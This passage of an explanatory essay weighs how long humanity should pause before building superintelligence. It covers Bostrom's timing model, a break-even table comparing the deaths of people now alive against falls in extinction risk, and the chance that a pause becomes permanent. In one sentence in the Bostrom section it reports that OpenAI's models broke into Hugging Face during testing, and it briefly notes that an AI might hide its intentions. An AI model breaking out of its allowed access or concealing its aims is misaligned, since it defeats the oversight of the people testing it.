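| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

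Waiting is worthwhile as long as a year of research saves more people, on average, than ordinary causes kill in that year. If research is fast, a short wait is enough, and if it is very slow, waiting gains little. Long delays make sense only when the risk is high and research is fairly slow but still makes useful progress.

The model overstates the cost of a short pause because it uses a yearly death rate of 1/40, which would mean 200 million deaths next year, more than three times the real number. An average of 40 years of remaining life is about right, but most of those deaths will come later, as people age. With the real death rate of about 0.75%, the best delay for a 20% risk that halves every year rises from 2.6 years to 4.4, and the risk at launch falls from 3.4% to about 1%.

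Bostrom also considers the case where research speeds up once AGI exists, because researchers can then test the real system. He expects progress to be very fast for weeks or months, fast for about a year, and slower after that. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to reach AGI quickly, then pause for months or a few years before releasing it. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". It is close to the "surgical pause" and just as hard to time. His model also assumes that AI is dangerous only after release, but OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face while the company was still testing them.

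The old, the ill and the poor have the most to gain from an early launch and the least to lose, so giving their interests extra weight makes the best delay even shorter. But people's views depend on how risky they think AI is as well as on their age. In *full speed ahead*, Häggström, who is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he is 65, calls accelerating AI in present circumstances "abhorrent".

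In a note to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom recommends not fixating on the paper's numbers. He had also meant to analyse the interests of future generations, but left them out because the paper was already long.

### A break-even calculation

A simpler calculation estimates how much a pause must reduce the risk of extinction to be worthwhile. About 60 million of the world's roughly 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75%. If safe superintelligence would have prevented those deaths, a one-year pause benefits people now alive, on balance, when it lowers the chance of extinction by more than about 0.75 percentage points.

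The last column of the table adds an illustrative 0.1% yearly risk that some other catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic, wipes out humanity during the pause.

| Length of pause | Fall in AI extinction risk needed | Needed with the other risk added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.75 points | 0.85 points |
| 5 years | 3.7 points | 4.2 points |
| 40 years | About 50 points | About 52 points |
| 100 years | About 99 points | Just over 99 points |

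The first two rows use today's death rate. The last two are rough estimates that allow for today's population getting older, since almost everyone alive today will die within a century.

The calculation makes several simplifications:

- **Superintelligence stops all deaths, for everyone.** If it prevented only a third of them, a one-year pause would need to lower the risk by only 0.25 points.
- **Medicine doesn't improve during the pause.** Existing AI might help to find new treatments. Bostrom doubts that this would save many lives quickly, because clinical trials are slow, but he thinks an effective treatment for ageing could justify a much longer wait.
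- **Only deaths count.** People who died during a long pause would still have lived out their normal lives, while those killed by AI would not. Counting years of life therefore makes waiting look slightly better.
- **The pause removes nearly all the risk from AI.** If some remained, the required fall would be a little smaller, because superintelligence would then save fewer people on average.

The extra two years that Amodei wants for alignment research would pass this test if they lowered the risk by at least 1.5 percentage points. If research halved a 20% risk every year, two years would lower it by 15 points, to 5%.

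A halt lasting decades is harder to justify if only people now alive count. If the risk of extinction is 10%, a pause of more than about 14 years does them more harm than good, even if it removes the risk completely. Scher and colleagues think a 10% risk would justify their agreement, which might last for decades, so they need to count future generations as well. Yudkowsky and Soares don't need to, because they think extinction is far more likely than 10%.

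The interests of people now alive can hardly justify the Long Self-Correction on their own. If it takes centuries, they will all die before it finishes, so for them it is no different from a permanent ban. On Bostrom's assumptions, they should accept that only if launching superintelligence was at least 97% likely to kill them. Dai might reply that flawed people would not use even a well-behaved superintelligence to give everyone a long and happy life. In that case, people now alive would lose less by waiting, but their loss would have to be far smaller to justify the delay. His proposal therefore depends mainly on the value of future lives, or on a duty not to do something terrible with so much power.

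Counting future lives doesn't justify waiting indefinitely either. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the one-off risk of launching AI against the yearly risk of other catastrophes, and finds that it can easily be rational for humanity to accept a few per cent risk from AI. If the yearly risk of extinction from other causes were 0.1%, humanity would have a 63% chance of dying out during a thousand-year pause. The 10-million-year delay in Bostrom's 2003 argument makes sense only if humanity is almost perfectly safe while it waits, which is why Ord wants humanity to deal with other dangers before the Long Reflection begins.

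### A pause that nobody ends

All these figures are for a pause that ends on time. If a one-year pause had a 10% chance of lasting 40 years instead, it would have to reduce risk by about 5.7 percentage points, rather than 0.75, to be justified for people now alive.

People who count all future lives would hardly mind an extra 39 years of waiting, but they have more to fear from a pause that never ends. If humanity needs superintelligence to achieve most of what it could, a permanent ban would be almost as great a loss as extinction. For them, a pause is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than the chance that it becomes permanent.

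Barnett argued in 2023 that governments would extend a temporary pause by default. Nobody can prove that a new AI system is safe, particularly if it might hide its intentions, so a government that demanded proof might wait for decades or centuries. The longer it waited, the larger the jump in capability it would expect when the pause ended, which would give it another reason to hesitate. People who feared for their jobs or disliked change would also campaign to keep the pause.

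He cites Germany, which suspended its oldest nuclear reactors for three months after the Fukushima accident in March 2011. They never restarted, and the country closed its last reactors in 2023. He also mentions the United States, where building a nuclear plant is legal but regulation has helped keep capacity roughly flat since 1990.

Japan, where the accident happened, had shut down all its reactors by 2013 but began restarting them in 2015. It has little fuel of its own and had to import more gas and coal, while Germany had plenty of coal and could trade electricity with its neighbours. Germany had also passed a law in 2002 to phase out nuclear power and had weakened it only a few months before the accident, so the pause returned the country to a policy that many voters already supported. Pauses seem more likely to last when people already dislike the technology and have a substitute for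 it.

AI is more like nuclear power in Japan in that nothing else offers the same benefits. But the public's dislike of superintelligence, shown in the polling for the *Statement on Superintelligence*, is more like the German case.

Barnett estimated a 10–50% chance that governments would hold back advanced AI for more than ten years with no fixed end date, but he didn't think a permanent pause was particularly plausible. He also argued that a long pause would be very hard to enforce. The price of computing power has halved every two to three years since 1945, so even if a ban made chips 11 times as expensive, prices could return to their starting level within about a decade. Better algorithms would shorten the delay further.

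These points make an accidental permanent ban less likely, but they lead Barnett to think that countries would probably need a world government with the powers of a police state to keep a pause going for more than a few decades. He thinks the habits people learned under that government might outlast the pause. Bostrom argues that a pause by a single company ends by itself when a rival catches up, whereas a strict worldwide ban is much harder to evade and so leaves nowhere for AI development to start again.

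Some people would make a pause permanent on purpose. Alexander's Plan A includes an option to "fortify" a pause so that it lasts indefinitely. Governments would have to decide whether to allow such steps while designing the agreement, since they might not be able to reverse them later.

### Would investors come back?

A pause could also last longer than intended if investors pulled out. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) argues that only cheaper chips and rapidly growing investment drive AI progress. Investment depends on momentum, and markets are easily scared, so a pause would probably bring an "AI winter", a period when funding dries up. Progress would then depend on the slow improvement of chips. The essay concludes that now may be the best chance humanity will ever have to build superintelligence.

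If cheaper chips were the only source of progress, and the computing power a dollar buys kept doubling every two and a half years, a hundredfold increase would take about 17 years. That would be a lot to give up for a one-year pause, and about an eighth of the people now alive would die in the meantime. But this calculation leaves out better algorithms. If they also kept tripling what each chip could do every year, as Scher and colleagues estimate, the same gain would take a little over three years. Either way, progress would be delayed rather than permanently ended.

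History also suggests that investment would return after a pause. Funding for AI fell in the 1970s and again from the late 1980s, and recovered both times. In 2010, after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, the United States halted deepwater drilling in the Gulf of Mexico for about five months. Oil production there fell for several years but reached a new record in 2016. Oil companies were returning to an established business, whereas AI investors are betting on systems that don't exist yet and might sell their shares if they thought another pause was likely. But AI companies already earn a lot from their existing models, and most pause proposals would let them continue to.

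### Would anyone forget?

In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026) finds the fear of a permanent pause "kind of crazy", though she allows that she may be missing something. She compares it to someone who is on fire and doesn't want the fire put out in case they can never get warm again. Forever is a long time, she says, and people are unlikely to forget about something so valuable. She argues that insisting otherwise means assuming that people today are much more capable of acting sensibly than the people who come after them, and accepting huge risks to keep those later people from making the decision.

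The moratorium on recombinant DNA experiments supports her view. It began in 1974 and ended with the Asilomar conference in 1975. Interest in the technology's potential survived the pause, and by 1982 human insulin made by genetically altered bacteria was on sale.

Genetically modified crops are a less reassuring example. The European Union approved no new ones from 1998 to 2004. It then resumed approvals, but two decades later its farmers were growing only one, a type of maize, mostly in Spain. Europeans knew what they were giving up, because these crops were grown on a huge scale in the Americas. But Europeans didn't want the crops enough, and they could import what they needed.

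A pause can therefore last without anyone forgetting why the technology is valuable. Bostrom compares the problem to a swimmer at the edge of cold water, who sincerely means to get in but would always rather do it in a minute. Different people might also make the decision each time, and if they are always fairly young and healthy, they may always prefer to wait a few more decades. In practice many leaders are old. Trump is 80 and Xi is 73, so on Bostrom's reasoning they should be in a hurry. But Sanders is 85 and wants to ban superintelligence permanently, so old age doesn't always make politicians want to hurry.

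Grace's point about later generations is harder to answer. If people in 2080 understand AI better than anyone does now and still choose not to build superintelligence, they may be right. Dai, who thinks people today are bad at this kind of decision, has reason to leave it to later generations, provided they have become wiser. The danger is that they might want to end the pause and be unable to, because the authority enforcing it has become too powerful or one country can veto any change. An agreement that expires unless governments renew it, as Finke proposes, would protect their choice better than one that lasts until everyone agrees to end it.
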